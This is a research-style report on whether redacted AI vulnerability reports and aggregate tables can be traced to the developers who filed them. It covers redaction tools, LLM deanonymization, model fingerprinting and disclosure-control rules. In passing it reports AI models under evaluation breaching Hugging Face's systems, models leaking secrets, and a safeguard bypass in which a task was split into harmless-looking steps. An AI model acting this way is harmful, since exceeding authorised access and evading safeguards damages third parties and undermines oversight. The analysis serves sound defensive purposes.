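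The same experiment suggests that people do not agree on how to correct some errors. The 85 human participants matched the benchmark's labels on 89.4% of the passages that should always be removed, such as access keys, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context.

### Why commercial secrets are harder to find

Most commercial secrets belong to that second group. A phone number is recognisable in any document, but no list could cover every fact that C would rather hide from B. McDonald (2019), in a thesis on government records, points out that sensitivity usually depends on what a document says and about whom, and that the vocabulary of confidential material varies greatly between collections. The sentence "We ran the filter before labelling" would be harmless in a textbook but reveals a secret in C's report, because it describes what C did.

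A tool that reads only the report also can't tell what the public already knows. In European drug regulation, for example, companies can ask the European Medicines Agency to black out commercially confidential information before it publishes their clinical trial documents, and the agency's guidance gives prior publication as a ground for refusal. Companies made such requests in seven of the 46 Covid-19 cases published in 2022, and the agency accepted redactions in three. The trade publication Citeline reports in *EMA Rejects 76% Of Requests To Label Info In Clinical Reports* that much of the supposedly confidential material was already public. A detector trained on companies' own requests would therefore hide too much. Web search could help it check what is already public, but the answer would change whenever C published a paper.

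Labelled examples are scarce too. *SARA* (2024) notes that several earlier studies of sensitive government records all used the same collection of 3,801 documents. *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020) had to build its tests from internal Enron and Monsanto documents that had become public. Firms have good reason not to share examples of live trade secrets.

There seems to be no public benchmark for finding trade secrets, or for finding confidential details in AI incident reports. Some recent related benchmarks instead test whether AI assistants respect confidentiality while doing office work. *CI-Work* (2026), for example, found that leading models broke confidentiality rules in 16% to 51% of cases.

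The closest match is *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026), a benchmark of 514 texts. Of these, 342 are Enron emails, and the rest are government emails and student essays. Each text comes with written confidentiality policies, covering matters such as investment details and business strategy. The researchers broke the texts into 8,053 facts, including some that a reader could only infer. After each redaction, a separate model checked which facts a reader could still work out.

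Deleting words and phrases removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive facts and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. Rewriting the text removed more sensitive facts. The most thorough combination of model and method, two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini, removed 80.9% of them but kept only 37.6% of the harmless facts. The models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better, but every model tested lost more harmless facts as it removed more sensitive ones.

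### What 99% recall means for 40 reports

A report is safe only if the tool catches every sensitive passage in it, so even a tool with 99% recall can leave many reports unsafe. Suppose each of the 40 reports contains 40 sensitive passages (an invented figure) and the tool's errors are independent. The chance that it catches all 40 passages in a report is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The tool would therefore catch every sensitive passage in about 27 of the 40 reports and miss at least one in each of the other 13.

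| Recall | Expected misses among 1,600 passages | Expected clean reports out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 0 |
| 95% | 80 | 5 |
| 99% | 16 | 27 |
| 99.9% | 1.6 | 38 |

At 80%, the best recall that Larooij and Graus got from a local model, practically no report would come out clean.

Errors are rarely independent. A tool that doesn't recognise the name of C's supplier will probably miss it every time. The 16 misses expected at 99% recall could all fall in one report, leaving 39 clean, or in 16 different reports, leaving 24 clean. A second tool catches fewer of the first tool's misses than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because both are likely to miss the same unusual passages.

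A detail that the detector misses doesn't always reveal the developer. B can learn almost nothing from one test size left in the report, but might identify the developer from the supplier's name alone. Recall figures usually count both misses equally, so a scheme would do better to measure recall separately for the details it most wants to hide.

### What over-redaction does to C's report

Larooij and Graus give recall more weight than precision because a missed secret usually does more harm than an unnecessary flag. This weighting makes sense when a person reviews every flag before any text is removed. If the tool edits C's report without that review, false alarms can defeat the report's purpose.

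If the local model did as well on C's report as on the White House documents, it would flag 32 of the 40 sensitive passages and 27 harmless ones. One of those false alarms might be the phrase "that switched between two languages". If that phrase and the later mention of mixed-language examples were removed, D would know that a classifier had missed some dangerous requests but not which requests to try.

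A tool can do the same damage without making any errors. If C's policy lists data preparation, test coverage and repairs as confidential, a perfect detector would produce something like this: "A safety classifier missed dangerous requests that switched between two languages. [Removed.] The developer [removed] and saw no misses in more than 500 requests." D could check for the fault but would have to find the misplaced filter without help. Precision and recall would both be 100%, because they measure how well the tool followed C's policy. A scheme therefore has to test separately whether an engineer at another company can still use the result.

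### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A language model can also generalise a passage instead of deleting it, turning "translated examples from Acme Data" into "additional training examples". It is hard to know when the new wording is vague enough.

*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a second model to simulate the attacker. This model reads the text and tries to infer a list of private facts about the writer. The rewriting model receives those guesses and changes the passages that led to them. Both steps then repeat on the new version.

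With C's report, the attacker might first guess that the developer buys translated data, and the rewriter would remove the word "translated". In the next round, the attacker might guess that the filter ran before labelling. The rewriter would make that vague too, and D would lose the most useful fact in the report. The loop does not distinguish confidential facts from facts that explain the vulnerability, so C has to decide beforehand which facts the attacker should look for.

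Real attackers can also search the web. In a study first released in May 2026, Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested rewriting against AI agents that do so. They started with 1,250 published interviews in which professionals describe how they use AI, and kept the 53 whose speakers an agent had managed to identify. Their own system, AURA, works in stages:

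1. An agent with web search tries to identify the speaker. From the clues it used, a model adds categories such as "research area" or "software used" to a standard list of eight, which includes age, location and occupation.
2. The loop of attacker and rewriter runs for up to five rounds. The program compares the result with the original and treats every passage that changed as risky.
3. A model writes four sets of replacements for the risky passages, leaving everything else as it was.
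4. Other models score each version for what it still reveals and what it has lost. Among versions that are not too specific, AURA picks the one that reveals least. Usefulness only breaks ties.

Three attacking models with web search then tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten interviews. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about who each speaker was with facts about how they used AI. A pair counted as preserved only if a reader could still recover both facts.

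| Method | Speakers identified out of 53 (range across attackers) | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition (Microsoft's Presidio) | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| The earlier loop by Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, standard list of eight | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, list extended for each interview | 0–7 | 72–76% |

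Removing names left at least half the speakers identifiable, or very nearly. Detailed instructions protected speakers less than brief ones, probably because the detailed ones told the model to keep most of the text. Extending the list of details to remove for each interview reduced identifications and removed little extra information. A fixed list can miss identifying details, such as a pair of languages, whether a model or a human editor uses it.

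The sample is small, so even the best result, no identifications in 53 attempts, is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%. The researchers also chose interviews in which an agent had already identified the interviewee, so the rates would be lower for ordinary interviews.

For AI reports, though, the figures are more likely to be too optimistic. The attackers had to pick one person out of everyone with a trace on the web, whereas B has to pick one developer out of five. The information loss would probably also be worse. The AURA version that kept the most pairs preserved 97.5% of the facts about how speakers used AI but only 75% of the facts about who they were. An interview can still be useful to a researcher without the speaker's job title, but in C's report the order of the processing steps is both a clue to the developer and the cause of the fault. Li and colleagues found that details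 of occupations and specialised workflows were among the most likely to disappear, and a vulnerability report mostly describes such workflows.

### Invented facts and altered causes

Unlike blacking out a passage, rewriting it can introduce errors. Jeon and colleagues found that 3.36% of the facts in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 had no basis in the originals. Some of these were harmless, such as a changed first name.

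Li and colleagues asked people whether rewritten passages contained false information. By majority vote, 13% of AURA's did. The figure was 19% for the earlier loop, 31% for a single rewrite with detailed instructions and 50% for one with brief instructions, but each of those three figures is based on only 16 passages. At AURA's error rate, about half of all five-passage reports would contain false information if errors were independent.

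Where the error falls matters most. If a model changed "a filter run before labelling removed the examples" to "a labelling error removed the examples", the sentence would still read well and would hide C's secret. But engineers at D would inspect their labelling, find nothing wrong and conclude that they didn't have the fault, so a blank would have been better for them.

Some methods deliberately insert false information. *IncogniText* (2024) adds misleading hints so that an attacker guesses the wrong age or income for the writer, on the theory that this protects the writer better than removing the real clues. That may suit someone posting on a forum, but false details in a safety report could lead readers to the wrong cause. Readers who learned of the practice would also have reason to doubt every report in the scheme.

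D can't catch these errors because it never sees the original, so somebody at C or at the collector has to compare the two versions before release. AURA makes this easier by changing only marked passages. Li and colleagues suggest that an editor could use it only to mark passages and write the replacements by hand, which seems the better use of the tool with 40 reports a quarter.

### Where the tool runs

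Every detector has to read the raw report. If the collector runs the detector, C is still exposed to a leak or break-in at the collector. If C sends the report to a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider receives it, and that provider may be B.

C could run the tool itself. As a developer, it presumably has a capable model, and smaller models that anyone can download perform nearly as well on this task. Larooij and Graus ran their local model on a single graphics card, and its best recall came within a percentage point of the commercial model's. *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to rewrite the text, act as the attacker and judge what the text has lost. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) also adapts the adversarial loop to run locally. A collector that wants to apply one tool to everybody's reports could instead use protected hardware that hides the data from its own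 staff.

Running the model locally doesn't keep a text private if the model searches the web. AURA's first stage searches online for a text's distinctive details, so the search company would see some of C's most revealing phrases. To avoid this, C could list the risky details by hand or search a stored copy of public material.

A rewriter may also leak what it has read without stating it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but a second model, given the word and two stories, could pick the right story up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. When told to hide the word more actively, the writing model avoided the subject, which was also detectable. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found traces of a secret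 number even in lists of random integers.

A model can leak far more through a free-form story than through a few replaced phrases, and Holtzman and West found no leak in short jokes. The risk to C's report is therefore probably small, but there are so few candidates that even a weak hint could help B. C can reduce the risk by having the model mark the sensitive passages and an engineer replace them with general terms from a fixed list, such as "a data-preparation step".

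## How a redacted report can still be traced to its developer

A reader can sometimes identify the developer behind a redacted report even when no single sentence gives it away. If there are only six possible companies, combining several hints that each fit more than one of them may be enough.

### Three clues and six candidates

The edited version of C's report still says that the developer tested each language separately, retrained its safety classifier and ran a quality filter before labelling. Suppose an outside analyst looks for public material that matches and finds three things, all invented:

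- C's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, gives a score for each language and none for mixed requests.
- C's release notes mention an updated safety classifier in the same quarter.
- C has advertised for an engineer to clean training examples before they reach the people who label them.

Any of these matches could be a coincidence, since other developers also update classifiers and clean data. Suppose the analyst judges each match to be four times as likely if C wrote the report as if another developer did. For the release notes, that might mean an 80% chance that C's notes would mention an update if C wrote the report, and a 20% chance if another developer did.

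Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the analyst multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each clue. With six equally likely candidates, the odds on C start at 1 to 5:

1/5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 12.8

Odds of 12.8 to 1 correspond to a probability of 12.8/13.8, or about 93%. One clue raises C's probability from 17% to 44%, and two raise it to 76%. The table shows how the probability changes with the assumptions.

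| Situation (invented) | Probability that the suspected developer wrote the report |
|---|---|
| Three clues, six equal candidates | 93% |
| The reader works at B and can rule B out | 94% |
| Two of the three clues turn out to be the same fact | 76% |
| The editor makes each clue vaguer, so that it is only twice as likely under C | 62% |
| The clues point to F, and the reader knows that F filed 1 of the 40 reports | 62% |
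| Three clues, 1,000 equal candidates | 6% |

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. If C published its system card and release notes for the same launch, an analyst who counts them separately may be counting the launch twice. The analyst also has to judge how strong each clue is, and one who already suspects C will tend to overestimate it.

The analyst is helped mainly by the small number of developers. With 1,000 candidates, the analyst would need seven such clues to be more than 90% sure which developer it was.

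Whether 93% is enough depends on the reader. A competitor deciding which data suppliers to look into can act on a good guess. A newspaper would probably want confirmation, because even if the analyst's numbers are right, about one in 14 such guesses would be wrong. A developer named by mistake would have to deny a fault it never had, perhaps by revealing how its own system works.

### Where clues come from

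Release dates can help an attacker identify the developer because many repairs change a product. Replacing calendar dates with "day 0" and "day 19" offers limited protection when both events are public, because the interval between them remains. If C's report gave the number of days between the faulty classifier and the repaired one, a reader could search six release histories for two updates that far apart.

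System cards list the tests a developer ran, so a reader can guess which ones it didn't run. Job advertisements can reveal which languages, tools and processing steps a team uses, often before the company has announced anything.

In-house terms can reveal which developer wrote a report, and they are easy to overlook because the writer is used to them. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI (2026) refers to its Preparedness Framework and its Safety Advisory Group. Either term would identify the company to most people in the field. An editor from another industry might mistake both for ordinary office language, and a tool that searches only for the names of companies and people might miss them.

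Other organisations also publish clues to the developer's identity, and the developer can't control what they write. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI firms, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. A breached company has customers to warn and may disclose the incident before the developer finishes its investigation.

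### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would be hard to anonymise because several parties published so much about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the breach on July 16, when the company did not yet know which model was responsible, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone could download. OpenAI named itself on July 21, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

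More details came out within days. By July 29, Hugging Face had released a 23-page report and OpenAI a seven-point update, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported that the hacking lasted from July 9 to 13 and involved more than 17,600 actions.

If OpenAI had also filed a report with an anonymous sharing scheme, an editor's redacted version might have read: "In July, models under internal evaluation entered another company's systems and carried out about 17,600 actions. The developer has since tightened its research network and centralised its incident response." Anyone who had followed the news would recognise the incident. The two repairs alone might identify OpenAI, because its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes both in its plan of action.

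The editor could cut the month, the count and the repairs, leaving "models under evaluation entered another company's systems". That description is vague enough to fit other events, such as Gemini's hacking of three companies, but the other developers could learn no more from it than from a headline.

The timing of a report also affects whether it can be traced. If the scheme had circulated the report on July 17, its members would have learned that a fellow member's internal test was behind a breach that the victim could not yet explain. That would have narrowed the candidates from almost anyone with a capable model to a handful of companies. OpenAI's announcement four days later would then have identified the developer. A scheme can't recall a report from people who have read it, so an editor has to allow for facts that may become public later.

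Once OpenAI had named itself, readers could link it to any fact that appeared only in the report, such as which internal check had failed. The editor of a report on a publicised incident therefore needs to compare it with the public record and decide whether OpenAI would accept each additional fact being published under its name.

Small inconsistencies wouldn't protect the developer much. The Record found that the two companies' first accounts of the breach differed materially, yet nobody concluded that they were describing separate events. But this breach is an extreme case, and a flaw that C fixes in-house wouldn't get that kind of coverage.

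### Evidence from attempts to identify people

Most tests of re-identification by language models concern individuals, and the results need some translation before they apply to companies. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, built the largest of the interview tests. Their difficulty was that real anonymous interviews come without an answer key, so they wrote artificial ones about real people:

1. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages.
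2. A language model extracted facts about each person from those pages.
3. Another model wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. It hinted at the facts without giving names, and reviewers removed direct identifiers that slipped through.
4. The researchers told AI models to identify the speaker. Most could run up to ten web searches, with the original forum removed from the results.

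Of the 15 combinations of model and settings, the five best correctly identified the speaker in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models identified 15% to 28% of the speakers without search, using only what they had learned in training.

Removing names helped little. The researchers took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker, and masked names and similar details with Presidio, the entity-recognition tool that also did poorly in the tests of AURA. At least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them, and a single model, Kimi K3, reached the same rate on its own. This rate overstates the risk to an average interview, because the sample left out speakers whom no model had identified.

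The models' confidence ratings made the attack more practical. For the six strongest combinations with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model had marked as high or very high confidence. An attacker could therefore run a model on many reports and follow up only the confident answers.

Wrong identifications can harm people who weren't involved. In some cases the model gave a wrong answer even though a search had found the right person, and over 80% of those wrong answers named another specific individual. In a group of six developers, a similar mistake would attribute one developer's fault to another.

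*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers collected the users' posts, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of each user. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an attacker could try all 40 reports in the invented example for at most $160. The researchers warn that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide.

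The 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 are a more realistic test, since the speakers' names were never public. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked out the 24 scientists who had discussed published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that its redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had correctly identified nine.

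When Wen and Li tried all 1,250 interviews, they found only 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks, which required the same name to come up in at least three of four runs. No answer key exists to confirm the matches. The gap between about a quarter and 3.4% is probably due to what the speakers talked about. An attacker can look for the published project a scientist describes, but there is no such document to find when an office worker describes writing emails. Professors were also the easiest group to identify in the artificial interviews, and actors were the hardest.

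This is mildly reassuring for developers, because nothing on the web may describe C's misplaced filter and a search for it could come back empty. But having so few candidates makes a report much easier to trace. As Lermen and colleagues point out, an attacker with only two candidates will be right half the time by guessing. An attacker with six developers to choose from can skip the search for candidates and put all its effort into comparing the report with what each company has published. The risk can also grow after the report is released. Li noted this about scientists whose papers had yet to appear, and the same applies if C publishes a system card next year.

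Safeguards in commercial AI models offer limited protection against this kind of tracing. Li got round them by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless. Two of the five strongest combinations in the AgentDoxx test used models that anyone can download and run.

### Tests on companies

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether redacted AI vulnerability reports can be traced to their developers, but researchers have tried to identify companies in several other kinds of text. Much of this work is in finance, because a model that can identify a company may draw on share price movements in its training data and so appear better at forecasting than it is.

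Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names, dates and price movements from news about large American companies, then showed AI models 400 of the resulting summaries, each with four possible companies of similar size from the same sector. Commercial models picked the right company in 62% to 74% of cases. A guess based only on how often each company was in the news would have been right 28% of the time, and one freely available model was right 32% of the time.

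Because this test has so few candidates, it resembles the AI case more closely than the tests on people do. But its texts were already public, and the models may have been trained on the same news. The result is therefore a better guide to publicised incidents like the Hugging Face breach than to C's filter.

More thorough editing can work much better. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) disguised transcripts of calls in which company executives discuss results with investors. After an entity recogniser had masked the names, numbers and dates, a small language model could still name 67% of the companies. Repeatedly masking, testing and paraphrasing the transcripts reduced the figure to 9%.

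Both methods of disguise removed information useful for the study's main purpose, predicting cuts to a company's credit rating, but the loop lost no more than simple masking and protected far more companies. When the model had read the original transcripts, a rise of one standard deviation in the risk score went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a cut. The figure was 4.7 points after simple masking and 4.9 after the loop.

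For C, 9% is probably too low. The same small model disguised the text and guessed the companies, and a stronger attacker might notice clues that it missed. The companies also came from an index of about 3,000, so a random guess would be right about 0.03% of the time. If 9% can be identified from a group that large, many more could probably be identified from a group of six.

William Mullins reports a still more favourable result in a seminar abstract published by the University of Chile, which describes applying a similar loop of masking and paraphrasing to more than 500,000 financial news articles. Afterwards, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. In the articles where the models failed, the original and disguised versions were classified the same way, as good or bad news, more than 90% of the time. But a disguise that preserves whether news is good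 or bad could easily remove the cause of a fault from a vulnerability report, because the cause is a much more detailed fact.

Companies in court judgments can be identified even after editors remove their names, if the substance is left unchanged. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reports that researchers linked anonymised Swiss judgments from 2000–2018 with other public records. In less than an hour, and without needing a modern language model, they identified the drug companies and medicines in 84% of the judgments.

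These tests suggest that masking names alone will usually fail to hide well-known companies. It is less clear whether heavily edited reports of faults that aren't publicly known can be traced. A scheme could partly check this for its own reports by trying to identify the developer from each one before release.

### What quoted output reveals about a model

A report may include a transcript of the model's output, and the text can point to the developer. Models differ in the words they use most, the length of their answers and how often they use lists. Researchers call such a pattern a fingerprint, and identifying a model from it is much like recognising an author by their style.

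Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They converted each answer into numbers describing its layout, grammar, words, letter sequences and meaning. They then trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the model family from these numbers, and tested it on answers to prompts not used in training.

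The classifier named the right family 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It scored 52% using layout alone and 80% using only words and letter sequences, so removing bullet points offers little protection. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase every answer, and they removed formatting, capitals, punctuation, and some words from the beginning and end. After these changes, the classifier was still right 56% of the time.

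The last two columns of the table put these results in the terms of the Bayesian example. At 81% accuracy, the classifier names each of the seven wrong families less than 3% of the time on average, so its answer is a clue of strength 31, compared with 4 for each of the analyst's matches. The calculation assumes that six developers' models are as easy to tell apart as these eight families, and that the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly among the wrong ones.

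| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy among eight | Strength as a clue | Probability for the named developer, from six equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answer | 81% | 31 | 86% |
| Full paraphrase | 72% | 18 | 78% |
| Formatting, capitals, punctuation and both ends removed | 67% | 14 | 74% |
| Both treatments | 56% | 9 | 64% |
| Both treatments, 50 words only | 22–27% | 2–3 | 28–34% |
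| Raw answer to a rewriting task | 36% | 4 | 44% |

On these assumptions, a raw transcript is a stronger clue than any two of the analyst's matches combined. If an editor removed two of the three matches from C's report but attached an unedited answer, a reader could still be 96% confident of the developer's identity.

Those figures come from long, open-ended answers, about 95% of which ran to more than 50 words. Many transcripts would give the classifier less evidence, and a one-line answer would give it little. Accuracy also dropped to 36% for rewriting a given text and 39% for combining several sources, because such tasks leave a model less freedom. However, it was 85% for explanations and 95% for arguments and advice, and an answer to a dangerous request will often be an explanation. The classifier also chose from a fixed list of models and had seen examples from each. Modarres and colleagues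 didn't test whether a classifier trained on a company's public models would recognise an unreleased one.

Including the user's request makes the attack easier, because B could send the same request to all six developers' models and compare their answers with the one in the report. The researchers imitated this in a version of the test by subtracting the average of the eight models' answers to each prompt, which left only what was distinctive about each answer. Accuracy based on meaning alone rose from 66% to 84% for raw text, and from 42% to 59% after both treatments. B might get fewer usable answers in practice, because a model that has since been repaired would refuse the request.

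The developer usually needs the request and not the answer, so the report can leave out the text of a dangerous answer and describe it in a sentence, such as "the model gave working instructions". The developer loses very little information this way unless the fault lies in the wording of the answer, for example when a model switches to another language halfway through.

A report can hint at its developer even without a transcript. If C uses its own model to rewrite the report, the wording may resemble that model's style. The 36% accuracy on rewriting tasks suggests that this clue is modest, about as strong as the job advertisement. C could avoid leaving this clue by using the same widely available model as everyone else in the scheme.

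Transcripts can also reveal the developer more directly, because a model may say what it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) collected data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models whose names are hidden, and asked the models who they were. It traced 64 unreleased models to ten companies from their replies, but could not identify another 14. An editor should search a transcript for such statements, including indirect ones such as the name of the company that trained the model.

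Some harmless-looking output can be highly distinctive. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355, and their classifier identified the right model from a single list 93% of the time. Ordinary reports won't contain such lists, because the attacker has to ask the model for them. Developers can also plant a watermark in their models' output, a hidden signal that someone with the right key can detect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, explain that identification without a planted signal is generally probabilistic. Such identification may therefore be enough for a competitor to make a private guess but be poor evidence in court.

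An agent's actions can also reveal which model controls it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a classifier could reliably identify the model controlling a web browser from a record of its actions while it looked for information or shopped. The classifier was much less reliable at recognising that an agent was not on its list of candidates. *AgentTrace* (2026) sets out a similar task using the commands that an agent sends to software tools and the errors it gets back. US federal guidance tells developers to preserve logs like these after an incident. Replacing these logs with a short summary protects the developer better, but other engineers then have to trust the summary's account of what the agent did.

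## Publishing totals when there are only a few developers

A collector can avoid most of these clues by publishing only totals, since readers then have no transcript, timeline or turn of phrase to examine. But a total that covers only a few developers can still reveal a lot about one of them. Statistical agencies face this problem with business surveys. If a region has only one mining company, a table of turnover by industry and region reveals that company's turnover.

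Agencies therefore test each figure before publishing it, and usually withhold it if it would reveal too much about one contributor. A reporting scheme could apply the same tests to the eight classifier failures in the invented example, of which two were at A, one at B and five at C.

The collector has to count developers, not reports, as the contributors. Five of the eight reports are C's, so the total has fewer than eight contributors. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter in sdcTools' handbook, makes the same point about companies with several branches. The agency must add each company's branches together before it tests the figure.

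### Three tests for a published total

In the formulas below, X is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution to it and x₂ is the second largest. For the classifier failures, X = 8, x₁ = 5 (from C) and x₂ = 2 (from A).

The simplest test sets a minimum number of contributors, m:

Withhold the total if fewer than m developers contributed to it.

The usual minimum number of contributors to a published total is three, according to sdcTools. With one contributor, the total is that developer's own figure. With two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With three, no developer can work out another's exact figure without help. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) cites a higher threshold in the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, a British law that forbids official reports to reveal how many businesses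 supplied figures on a product if fewer than five did.

Requiring a minimum number of contributors doesn't help much when one is far larger than the rest. In an example from the same guidance, five people earn £1,000, £70, £60, £50 and £40 a week, and an agency publishes the average of £244. The person earning £70 can multiply the average by five, subtract £70 and conclude that the top earner makes at most £1,150.

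The dominance rule deals with this by limiting the share that the n largest contributors may supply:

Withhold the total if x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X.

Agencies write the rule as (n, k). Under a (1, 60) rule, they withhold any total of which one contributor supplies more than 60%.

The p% rule starts from the attack itself. The contributor best placed to estimate the largest figure is the second largest, which can subtract its own figure from the total. A would calculate 8 − 2 = 6 and know that C had at most six failures. This overshoots the truth by one, the amount left after removing both A's and C's contributions. The rule requires the overshoot to be at least p% of the largest figure:

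Withhold the total if X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

Agencies typically choose a p between 5 and 25, according to the Government Analysis Function. The table shows several versions of each test applied to the eight failures.

| Test | Calculation (invented figures) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | 3 | Publish |
| At least 5 contributors | 3 | Withhold |
| Dominance (1, 60) | C supplies 62.5% | Withhold |
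| Dominance (1, 75) | C supplies 62.5% | Publish |
| Dominance (2, 90) | C and A supply 87.5% | Publish |
| p% rule, p = 10 | 1 left over, at least 0.5 needed | Publish |
| p% rule, p = 25 | 1 left over, at least 1.25 needed | Withhold |

So the collector could justify either decision by choosing its parameters. The British guidance leaves the choice to whoever is responsible for the data, based on how much risk they will accept.

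Suppose A had four failures instead of two. The total would be ten and C would supply only half, so the total would pass the (1, 60) rule, but A could still subtract its own four and learn that C had at most six. The p% rule gives the same result in both cases because A can estimate C's count equally closely in both. sdcTools recommends the p% rule and calls the common combination of a minimum number of contributors and a one-contributor dominance rule inadequate.

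Both sources tell agencies to keep p and k secret, because a reader who knows them can narrow down the figures. With counts this small, secrecy may offer little protection. A knows that the other developers had a total of six failures. If one developer had all six, there would be only two contributors, and either a three-contributor minimum or the p% rule would have stopped publication. If A knows that the collector uses either test, it can conclude that no other developer had more than five failures, which is C's actual count.

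A developer can also agree to accept the risk. The collector then applies the p% rule to the largest contributor that has not consented. If C consented, that would be A, with two failures. At p = 25, the rule would require only 0.5 failures to remain after removing A's and C's contributions, and one would remain. The collector could then publish the total of eight failures with only C's consent.

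### What contributors can subtract

The contributor attack works even on totals that pass the tests. If the collector publishes 8 failures in 40 reports, A can subtract its own 2 failures in 14 reports. A then knows that its competitors had 6 failures in 26 reports, or 23%, compared with its own 14%, but not which competitors had the failures.

If A and B pool their figures, they can subtract their three failures from the total of eight and conclude that C, D, E and F had five. If they also know that only C released a new classifier that quarter, they will probably attribute all five to C. To guard against such pooling, the collector would have to subtract the three largest contributions in the p% rule instead of two. That leaves 8 − 5 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the total fails at any value of p.

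sdcTools considers such coalitions unlikely in business statistics, and the British guidance accepts the risk. Among six AI developers it may be somewhat higher. Competitors don't have to conspire for one person to know two companies' figures. sdcTools gives the example of a financial adviser who works for several firms. An outside assessor with several developers as clients, or an engineer who moves from A to B, could be in the same position.

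Developers can also expose a competitor's figure by publishing their own. sdcTools gives the example of a total for 100 companies, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and have to publish their figures. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last company's. In the same way, if A and B published their numbers of classifier failures in their system cards, any reader could work out C's number, which otherwise A and B could only do by combining their figures.

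### Why withholding one figure can empty a table

Suppose the collector wants to show how many of the classifier failures caused harm. It divides the 40 reports as shown below. Only the single incident, which is C's, fails the tests.

| Cause (invented) | Flaws and near misses | Incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in training data | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Other causes | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

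Leaving only that cell blank would not hide its value, because a reader could subtract 7 from 8. The collector therefore has to blank out the 7 as well, and also the 5, which a reader could subtract from the 6 in the incidents column. If the 27 stayed, a reader could subtract it from 32 or 34 and then work out the other three figures. So the collector has to remove all four interior figures.

Statisticians call the removal of these extra figures complementary or secondary suppression. The Government Analysis Function says that protecting one unsafe figure may require removing up to three others, as here. Readers can still work out limits for each blank. For example, the number of incidents caused by training data must lie between zero and six, because there were only six incidents in total. For larger tables, software calculates these limits and picks the blanks that lose the least information.

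Complementary suppression usually removes a smaller share of cells from large tables. In tests reported by sdcTools on artificial tables with 460 to 148,140 cells, two programs removed 4% to 17% of cells this way. But real business tables can lose far more once the unsafe figures themselves are counted. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) reports that over 60% of the more than 3.6 million cells in the US government's quarterly tables of employment and wages are blank.

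### Comparing two safe totals

Differencing means subtracting one published table from another. Suppose the collector publishes one table showing that six developers filed 40 reports, and another showing that the five who also took part in the previous quarter filed 39 of them. Both totals pass every test described above, but anyone who knows that F is the newcomer can work out that F filed one report. If both tables also list eight classifier failures, the reader learns that F's report was about something else.

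An attacker may be able to ask for the second table. The British guidance describes a freedom-of-information request for an industry's turnover excluding one business. Subtracting the answer from the published total gives that business's turnover. Suppressing cells generally doesn't prevent this, so the guidance advises agencies to use the same categories in every table. An AI scheme could do the same and also fix its membership list and publication dates in advance.

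Finer categories give readers more figures to subtract from one another and leave fewer developers behind each figure. The total of eight failures covers three developers, but a subtotal for "failures on requests that mix two languages" might cover only C. Frequent updates also make developers easier to identify. If a running total of classifier failures rose from three to eight in the month after C released its classifier, readers could guess that the five new failures came from C.

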